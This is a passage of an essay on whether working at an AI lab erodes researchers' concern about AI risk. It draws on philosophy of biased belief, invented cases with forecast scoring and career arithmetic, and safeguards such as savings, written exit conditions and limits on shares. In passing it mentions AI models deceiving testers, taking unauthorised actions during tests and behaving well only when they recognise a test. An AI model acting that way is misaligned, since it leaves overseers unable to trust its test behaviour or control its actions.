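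In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory explains his belief and is also a good reason for it. A salary, by contrast, may explain why somebody thinks AI is safe without being evidence that it is.

White nevertheless doubts that discovering such a cause does much by itself to undermine a belief. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, reports one of White's examples: White wouldn't believe that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 if he hadn't studied philosophy, but that is no reason to doubt the date. According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White thinks these causes matter only because they draw attention to other problems, such as disagreement among intelligent people.

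Vavova argues that discovering what influenced a belief can show that the belief is unreliable, which is a problem even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, their agreement would not be reassuring. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He was later disturbed to notice that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments.

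She also imagines a volunteer who reads some data on pet therapy and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that they used subliminal cues to push half the participants towards that conclusion, and won't tell her which half she was in. The volunteer can't argue that, since pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been in the half that wasn't given the cues. Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken. To judge this, they must set aside the belief itself and the evidence for it.

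Suppose that after three years Ruth puts the risk at 10%. She can't rule out bias from the lab by arguing that the hidden-goal trials went well and that 10% is therefore right, because bias may have affected how she read the results. She has to set the trials aside and ask how likely someone with her colleagues and shares is to read such results too favourably. The lawsuit experiment, in which students interpreted the same documents in favour of their own side, suggests that the chance isn't small. Leo Gao's claim that lab employees tend not to foresee alarming failures suggests the same.

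Vavova's rule doesn't require Ruth to prove that she is unbiased before she trusts her own judgement. Vavova rejects that demand because hardly any belief could meet it. The mere possibility of bias isn't enough reason for Ruth to distrust her judgement, which supports Carlsmith's refusal to mistrust all his future conclusions.

Worsnip explains why Ruth can't settle the matter just by going over the evidence again. Motivated reasoning can affect which evidence people look for, how much weight they give it and even which side they think it supports. They don't notice this, and they end up with respectable arguments. When they re-examine those arguments, the same bias can operate again. He concludes that people should become less confident in a belief when they realise it is suspiciously convenient for them.

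A pattern of convenient beliefs is more suspicious than a single one. Worsnip's example is a judge who says she follows only the text of the law, but whose readings always match her politics. Ruth might have decided over three years that the risk is lower than she thought, that her lab is the most careful one, that a pause would backfire and that her shares don't influence her. Any one of these conclusions could easily be true, but she should be wary of having reached all four.

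Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence, and that some worries about the causes of beliefs then disappear. Two careful people could study the lab's trials and settle on 10% and 20% without either being irrational. But as Vavova points out, people can still violate their own standards. Ruth would violate hers if she accepted a kind of test from her own lab that she would dismiss from a rival.

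In practice, Ruth probably won't know whether the lab has biased her. In *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the worry is still a reason to try to resolve it, for example by checking the belief.

### People who warn about AI risk have incentives too

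Cohen could have kept his belief if he had independent reason to think Harvard was the worse influence, for instance because its professors were more charismatic. Lab employees sometimes make a similar argument about the people who warn of AI risk, who also have jobs and friends to lose.

In an online discussion of an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all valuable work, one reader found it hard to take the founders' reassuring arguments about AI in good faith. Another replied that the same suspicion applied to MIRI, which the commenter said paid its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000. The commenter argued that if the two men announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably stop and they would lose their jobs.

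This comparison has limits. Other commenters pointed out that Soares, a former software engineer at Google and Microsoft, could earn more by returning to industry, while one of Mechanize's founders might become a billionaire. One commenter put the starting salary for a safety researcher at OpenAI at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. So a MIRI researcher whom the labs would like to hire has little financial reason to stay pessimistic. People at MIRI whose skills don't interest the labs have more reason to, since its salaries are high compared with those at other charities and at universities.

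Yudkowsky replied that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice, first in 2001, when he realised that alignment might be a problem, and again in the early 2020s, when he decided that researchers wouldn't solve it in time. A donor had also given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. But both changes made him more pessimistic, so they are weak evidence that he could easily become less pessimistic.

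Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, defended himself by saying that he had publicly doubted the arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Yudkowsky could make a similar defense, since he was worried about AI risk long before anyone paid him well for it. This is good evidence that money didn't create either man's beliefs, but money could still make those beliefs harder to give up.

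Barnett also thinks that people's social groups influence them far more than money does. If he is right, salaries at MIRI matter less than the communities formed around AI risk. Someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe may find it as awkward to stop worrying as a lab employee finds it to start.

Ruth's original 25% may therefore have been influenced by the people around her. If living among alarmed friends had raised it by five points, losing those points at the lab would make her estimate more accurate, even if she lost them only because her new colleagues were calmer. So she can't assume that returning to 25% is the careful choice.

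### Can she name the evidence that moved her?

Four checks can help Ruth decide how much of her fall from 25% to 10% to trust. The first is to name the evidence behind it. She names the hidden-goal trials, which succeeded, and the models' much better behaviour in the lab's safety tests. If she could name nothing and just felt that the old fears were overblown, drift would be the more likely explanation, though people sometimes learn from hundreds of small observations they can't list.

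Passing this check alone means little, because motivated reasoning also produces the kind of respectable argument it requires. The check is harder to pass if Ruth must also name evidence she saw that pointed the other way. She remembers that models twice took unauthorised actions during tests. Both times she blamed the test software and left her estimate unchanged.

Someone who has become more worried can do the same exercise in reverse, by listing the failures she expected that never happened.

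### Would she have accepted it before she joined?

Ruth can't rely on her memory for this. Carlsmith's published work gives him a record of his earlier views, but even a long essay may not specify which results would change its author's mind or by how much.

Ruth wrote a page about this before her first day. She wrote that successful hidden-goal trials would lower her estimate to 17%, but that good behaviour in safety tests wouldn't reassure her, because models can learn to recognise a test. By those standards, the trials justify about eight points of her fall, and the other seven came from evidence she would once have dismissed.

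Those seven points aren't necessarily drift. Researchers might since have shown that the models behave just as well when they can't recognise a test, which the earlier Ruth would have accepted as a good reason to change her standard. But if she can't say what changed it, she should suspect that her surroundings did. She also shouldn't apply this check too strictly, because nobody can list every kind of good evidence in advance. If she accepted only what she had listed, she would be almost as unable to learn as someone who discounts all evidence.

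A written record also helps Ruth notice changes in what she is willing to give up, for instance if it names the kind of release that would make her resign. The other checks are less useful for this because they mainly test beliefs about the world.

### Do informed outsiders move when they see it?

If the trials are good evidence, they should persuade capable people who own no shares in the lab and aren't friends with its staff. Outsiders can be biased too, so Ruth should ask some people who were about as worried as she was, some who were more worried, and some who were less. Someone who has always dismissed AI risk may accept reassuring results too easily, and a committed pessimist may resist them too much.

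Carlsmith's old team at Open Philanthropy similarly wanted to lay out its reasoning about AI so that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust its staff could follow it and either agree or explain where it had gone wrong.

At a lab, secrecy often makes this impossible. The full report on the trials describes an unreleased model and methods that rivals could copy, so Ruth can't show it to anyone outside. She can only send her friends the company's public summary, which says that the team found most of the hidden goals. One friend drops from 30% to 27%. Another stays at 25% and asks how many goals the team missed, and who chose the models. Ruth knows the answers but isn't allowed to give them. She feels sure that her friends would agree with her if they could read the report, but she was trying to find out whether they would.

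She can learn from their reactions how convincing the summary is, but hardly anything about the report, so she should count this check as neither passed nor failed. Even if the summary had persuaded them both, she would need to be careful, because a company may publish reassuring results more readily than disturbing ones, and people who see only the reassuring ones will tend to become less worried.

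Outside testers or government researchers could sign confidentiality agreements and read the whole report. If several of them started with estimates near 25% and ended near 10%, Ruth would have good evidence that she had learned something. They would have to be free to disagree publicly, because a tester who needs the company's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften any criticism of this one.

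### Have her forecasts improved?

Ruth can also write down dated forecasts and score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In the year before she joined, Ruth gave a 30% chance to each of 20 alarming events, such as a new model deceiving its testers. Seven happened, so her score was

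(7 × 0.7² + 13 × 0.3²) ÷ 20 = 0.23

In her third year at the lab she gave each of 20 similar events a 20% chance, and again seven happened:

(7 × 0.8² + 13 × 0.2²) ÷ 20 = 0.25

She did slightly worse, although she knew much more. She expected four alarming events and seven happened, and the direction of that error matters more than her score. Bad luck could explain it, since seven or more would happen about 9% of the time if the events were independent and each had a 20% chance. AI incidents also tend to come in clusters, which makes an unlucky year more likely. To tell bad luck from bias, Ruth would need several years of forecasts, or outsiders' answers to the same questions.

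A better score wouldn't have proved Ruth's judgement sound either. Someone who sees internal test results should forecast the next six months well, but may still be badly wrong about superintelligence. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so Ruth has to judge her belief about that risk partly by her record on smaller questions.

Ruth's written standards support an estimate of about 17%. The two incidents she explained away and her optimistic forecasts are reasons to go a little higher, and the outsiders' reactions aren't evidence either way. She has good reason to be less worried than she was on her first day, but she hasn't found enough evidence to justify 10%.

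## How much should this count when deciding whether to take a lab job?

Ruth had three years of evidence about how a lab had changed her. Someone with only a job offer has to guess how the work might change their views and what harm that would do. 80,000 Hours thinks people should consider this in any decision, but doesn't treat it as a reason to refuse every lab job. That is about right, because for most people the direct effect of the job matters much more than the risk of drift, which should decide only close calls.

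### Why a changed view can cost more than a bad job

Someone who takes a useless job loses a year or two, but if a job changes her mind about AI risk for bad reasons, the mistake can still affect her decisions after she leaves. It can influence which job she takes next, whom she hires, what she tells policymakers and where she donates. An employee with $10 million in shares may have more influence through her donations than through her work.

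She may also pass the mistake on to people she mentors. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, has mentored about 50 junior researchers. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports that seven of them now work at major AI companies. If a mentor like Nanda stopped worrying about AI risk, some of his students might never come to worry about it.

Drift is also harder to correct than most career mistakes. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep asking whether their work is harmful, and to leave if it is. This is a good plan for someone whose role changes or whose company becomes reckless, but it works less well against drift, because employees have to assess their work using the same judgement that may have drifted. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, warns that drift may happen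 "slowly and sneakily" and says people should accept this possibility before they start.

People deciding whether to take a lab job have to weigh the harm of becoming less concerned about AI risk against the benefits of seeing a lab from the inside. Carlsmith had written about AI labs from a distance for years and expected to learn a lot at Anthropic.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris's median guess is that working at a lab would be as informative for him as seeing now what he would otherwise know about 2.5 months later. If so, access to secret news is a fairly small benefit of a lab job, though what an employee learns about how a lab makes decisions may stay useful for longer.

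### When drift tips the decision

Nadia, an invented researcher, is choosing between a lab and a safety nonprofit. She thinks her work after this job will do 100 points of good if her views stay sound, whichever job she takes. For each kind of drift, the expected cost is

extra chance of drift at the lab × share of later work it spoils × value of later work

She guesses that working at the lab adds 30 percentage points to her chance of a moderate softening, which would spoil a tenth of her later work, for an expected loss of 3%. She also guesses that it adds 4 percentage points to her chance of a complete reversal, which would spoil three quarters of that work, for another 3%. The complete reversal is much less likely, but it accounts for half of the total expected loss of 6%.

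The nonprofit job would do 15 points of good directly. Here is how it compares with three possible jobs at the lab:

| Job at the lab | Direct effect | Advantage over the nonprofit | Advantage after counting drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that needs unreleased models | 40 | 25 | 19 |
| Safety research she could do almost as well elsewhere | 19 | 4 | −2 |
| Product work that mainly speeds up AI | −20 | −35 | −41 |

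Drift in her views changes her decision only in the middle row. She should take the first job despite the drift and refuse the third even if she is certain her views would never change.

The result depends on her guesses. If she is three times as likely to drift as she thinks, the expected loss rises to 18 points, and the first job is still 7 points better than the nonprofit. If a reversal would lead her to spend her later career speeding up AI, doing as much harm as she would otherwise have done good, that possibility would subtract 8 points instead of 3. If learning how a lab works would make her later work 10 points more valuable, that would more than offset the original 6-point loss, and the middle job would be worth taking too.

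The result also depends on how soon she expects AI to transform the world. If she expects it within five years, and so values her later work at only 20 points, the expected loss from drift in that work falls to 1.2 points. But drift can also reduce the value of the lab job itself. If half of the 40 points in the first row depend on her opposing a dangerous release, and there is a 30% chance that she softens enough to keep quiet, the expected loss is another 6 points.

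These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about the direct effects. People who know the labs well disagree about whether the first job would do good or harm. So Nadia should spend most of her time finding out what the job would involve and what the company would do with her work. 80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of lab jobs mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI, and advises against them unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders.

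### Where supporters and critics disagree

Events in 2023 and 2024 made 80,000 Hours more concerned about people working at AI labs, but it still thinks a lab job is the best option for some readers. Its main objection is that these jobs can speed up dangerous technology. It discusses changes of belief separately, among the disadvantages for someone's later career.

Some critics advise everyone who asks against joining a lab, and drift matters more to their argument. A worried engineer might reply that she will work only on safety and refuse everything else. The critics answer that commercial pressure affects what employees think and say as well as what they work on, so she may not recognise when she ought to refuse. They also doubt that she could change the company's direction. She would have to become influential, keep her own views while doing so, and then persuade the company to act against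 its commercial interests. If she had an even chance at each step, she would have about a one-in-eight chance of managing all three.

The chance of becoming less concerned about AI risk is a strong argument against joining a lab to reform it, but a weaker one against doing ordinary technical safety work there. Nanda told Wiblin that most people who improve safety at DeepMind don't try to steer the company. A few senior people negotiate with the rest of the company, and the others support them by showing that a safety technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code. A researcher could become somewhat less worried and still do this work well.

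Nanda also used to think a safety team could make little difference. He assumed a company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything that wasn't. He now considers this "incredibly wrong", because people at a large company are busy and nobody has the job of looking for everything it has missed. A safety team can therefore find useful measures that nobody opposes but that would otherwise be adopted very late or never. If a company waits until a problem is urgent, it will probably try the standard fix of adding more training data, which Nanda doesn't expect to work for deception.

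Other supporters point to the stakes. If a lab has a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, someone who raises that to 20.01% saves 800,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion. Critics reply that she may also help the lab move faster, leaving everyone else less time to solve the problem. If that lowers humanity's overall chances by more than 0.01 percentage points, she has done harm. Nobody can measure effects this small, so each side's estimates mostly reflect what it already believes about the labs.

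Loss of concern matters most in one of the favourite scenarios of people who support taking lab jobs. Some safety researchers think that even ten worried people inside a careless company could substantially reduce the danger if their measures were cheap and didn't get in anyone's way. Others, including people with lab experience, reply that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder. But even if the ten could do a lot, they would have to stay worried for years among colleagues who weren't. If three of them stopped caring, the company might have nobody to replace them.

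Nanda's views show how hard it can be to tell whether a lab employee has learned from experience or drifted. He told 80,000 Hours that safety work that doesn't make models any more capable is probably bad, because the goal is to build models that do what people want. But Leo Gao of OpenAI listed the incentive to choose projects that improve capabilities as one way labs distort researchers' thinking. Nanda's argument could be correct regardless of who makes it, but someone who rejected it before joining a lab and accepts it two years later has good reason to ask what changed her mind.

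He also refuses to give his probability of catastrophe in public. He says people put too much weight on such numbers, and that the exact figure has little effect on what the AI safety community should do, since it should prepare for both easy and hard versions of the problem. If he is right, a drift in a safety researcher's estimate from 25% to 18% hardly matters. But it could matter a lot if she helps decide whether to release a model, or if her concern about the risk is the only reason she is willing to object.

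### Who should give drift more weight

A decision-maker at a lab has more reason to worry about drifting toward less concern about AI risk than an engineer who builds research tools. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says financial incentives are most worrying for people who make the key decisions about releases. These incentives are still a concern for everyone else, because they can shape the outlook of a junior employee who later becomes a decision-maker.

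A 24-year-old usually has less influence over a lab than a 45-year-old, but a change in her beliefs could affect more years of later work. 80,000 Hours thinks the skills and connections people gain early on can matter more than the direct effect of their first jobs. For the same reason, a change in their beliefs can matter more than anything they do in those jobs. Carlsmith had the advantage of working out his main views before he joined a lab, which most people in their first job haven't done.

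A worried researcher may be most useful at a company that employs few people like her, but her colleagues there are also the most likely to change her mind. Wiblin asked Nanda whether safety-minded people should consider such companies, and Nanda thought that certain people could do a lot of good there but that many would achieve little. The right person would know how to get things done in an organisation, create her own opportunities, be comfortable working with people she disagrees with on important questions, and be good at thinking independently. Nanda said he can hold views very different from those around him, but that this "requires active effort", and that anyone no better at it than he is should probably stay away.

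80,000 Hours says lab jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Many people believe that about themselves, but it is hard to judge. In Savoie's data on effective altruists, most of those who drifted away had been very confident that they wouldn't. Past behavior is a better test. If someone's politics changed each time she moved to a new city, or she came to admire each employer within a few months, she should expect something similar at a lab. Old friends may remember these changes better than she does.

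Savings affect whether an employee can afford to leave. 80,000 Hours uses the term "golden handcuffs" for pay so high that people stay after they think they should go. A large salary makes leaving easier only if the employee doesn't get used to spending it. Someone with $270,000 in savings who spends $90,000 a year could live for three years without a job. If their spending rose to $250,000 a year, the savings would last about 13 months.

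### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

80,000 Hours' main advice to lab employees is to stay close to people outside the company who also want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and it particularly warns against having only friends whose incomes depend on the company's success. This addresses social pressure. Suppose an employee's colleagues put the risk at 10% and her outside friends put it at 30%. If the friends account for a third of the influence on her, the two groups together will pull her towards about 17% rather than 10%. That is an improvement only if 17% is closer to the truth, so Carlsmith's plan to keep in touch with people who hold a variety of views is better than relying on friends who are all alarmed.

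The evidence that outside friendships protect lab employees from drift is suggestive at best. 80,000 Hours cites no studies for this safeguard or its others, and no known study has tested this one. Some of the effective altruists Jurczyk interviewed blamed their drift on losing touch with the community, but people may lose touch because they have already lost interest.

Outside contacts are also harder to maintain in some jobs than others. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that Anthropic's interpretability team generally didn't collaborate with outsiders, while its alignment science team and DeepMind's interpretability team did so more widely. Outside contacts may also carry a professional risk. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 allege that it punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers, according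 to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. An employee should find out what she may discuss before relying on outside colleagues to correct her.

If she can't afford to leave, she has a strong reason to decide that the job is fine. The Livermore weapons scientists, who had few other places to go, fit this idea. Savings and a readiness to quit could reduce that pressure. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, even if its shares and the wider AI industry lost value. But nobody has shown that employees with more savings keep their beliefs for longer. The main reason to save is that it makes leaving possible, which is useful whether or not it also protects her judgement.

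It may help to set a date for deciding whether to stay. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind, he wrote that he would join Anthropic for a year and didn't know what he would do afterwards (Carlini, *Career update*). A new employee who sets a fixed term has to choose to stay, whereas without one she might stay because nothing prompted her to leave. But she will make that choice after a year of the lab's influence, so she should write down before she starts what would make her leave.

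Writing down one's views has some experimental support as a way to resist group pressure. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own judgement went along with the group less often. A written record might similarly help a newcomer to a lab resist her colleagues' influence. But judging a line takes seconds, and the participants' first impressions were usually right. If a newcomer's estimate of AI risk is wrong, writing it down could make her cling to it, so she should also record what evidence would change her mind, in either direction.

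Conditions for leaving are hard to write. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, said that he couldn't name a test result that would make him halt development if he ran an AI company. His decision would depend on the safeguards, on any signs that the AI was trying to do harm, and on whether pausing would persuade others to act. An employee's decision to resign can be just as complicated. Still, some conditions are clear enough to write down. Carlsmith said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted. An employee could also promise to reconsider if her manager moved her from safety work to product work, or if the company punished someone for reporting a danger. She could give a friend a copy of her conditions and ask him to bring them up once a year. Like Anthropic's old pledge to pause, they won't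 bind her, but somebody will notice if she drops them.

Dated forecasts are meant to catch unwarranted optimism, but no known study has tested whether keeping them prevents drift. It is also hard to compare an employee's forecasts with outsiders' because she has secret information. Shlegeris guesses that such information gives employees a head start of about 2.5 months. If that's right, the employee could compare her forecasts with ones that well-informed outsiders make about the same events two or three months later. If theirs turn out better, she can't easily dismiss them by saying that the outsiders didn't know what she knew.

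Limits on equity have the best evidence, from the experiments on financial stakes and opposing roles. Refusing shares, or selling them as soon as the company allows, should reduce the bias, but none of those experiments tested whether giving up a stake restores someone's judgement. An employee who sells her shares could also put the money into other companies that depend on AI, which would leave much of the conflict in place. Carlsmith already owned some AI-related stocks before he joined Anthropic. One Anthropic employee considered giving away or refusing all of their equity, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one person there didn't have this bias. In a crisis, that might matter more than the effect on the employee's own thinking.

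Finally, a newcomer can negotiate the right to publish. Under Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic, he needs its approval to publish writing about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Publishing lets people who don't work with an employee see her reasoning, and they may notice a change in her views that her colleagues would welcome. There is no direct evidence that this prevents drift. Carlsmith also expected informal pressure, confidential information and a lack of time to make writing somewhat harder, and he planned to keep Anthropic's communications staff informed about what he was writing on AI. An employee who knows that communications staff will read her drafts may soften her criticism without being asked.

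### What people may say after they leave

Contracts can limit these safeguards even after someone resigns. Until May 2024, OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements that barred former employees from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed, according to 80,000 Hours. A job applicant who asked former employees about OpenAI could therefore have heard only polite answers, with no way of knowing why. The company ended the practice after a public outcry.

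Google DeepMind had a similar problem in late 2026. Its contracts barred staff from criticising the company, even after they left, and some researchers petitioned management to remove the restriction so they could discuss the dangers of AI. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which cites a Washington Post report, Google said it didn't plan to enforce the rule against former staff. The company had begun removing the rule from new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones. One employee said that if the rule wasn't enforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

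Such terms make it less useful for employees to stay worried, though they don't directly change what anyone believes. An employee who concludes that her company is reckless can leave but may not be able to explain why. The terms also distort the information that reaches applicants and the public. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) similarly concludes from the dismissals that autumn that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

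Before accepting an offer, an applicant should ask to see every agreement that would bind her after she leaves, including any condition on keeping shares she has already earned. She should also ask employers she might want to work for next how they would view her time at a lab. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent testers may hesitate to hire someone who has worked at one of these companies, especially if she still owns its shares. If they would turn her away, she will have fewer jobs to choose from when she wants to leave the lab.
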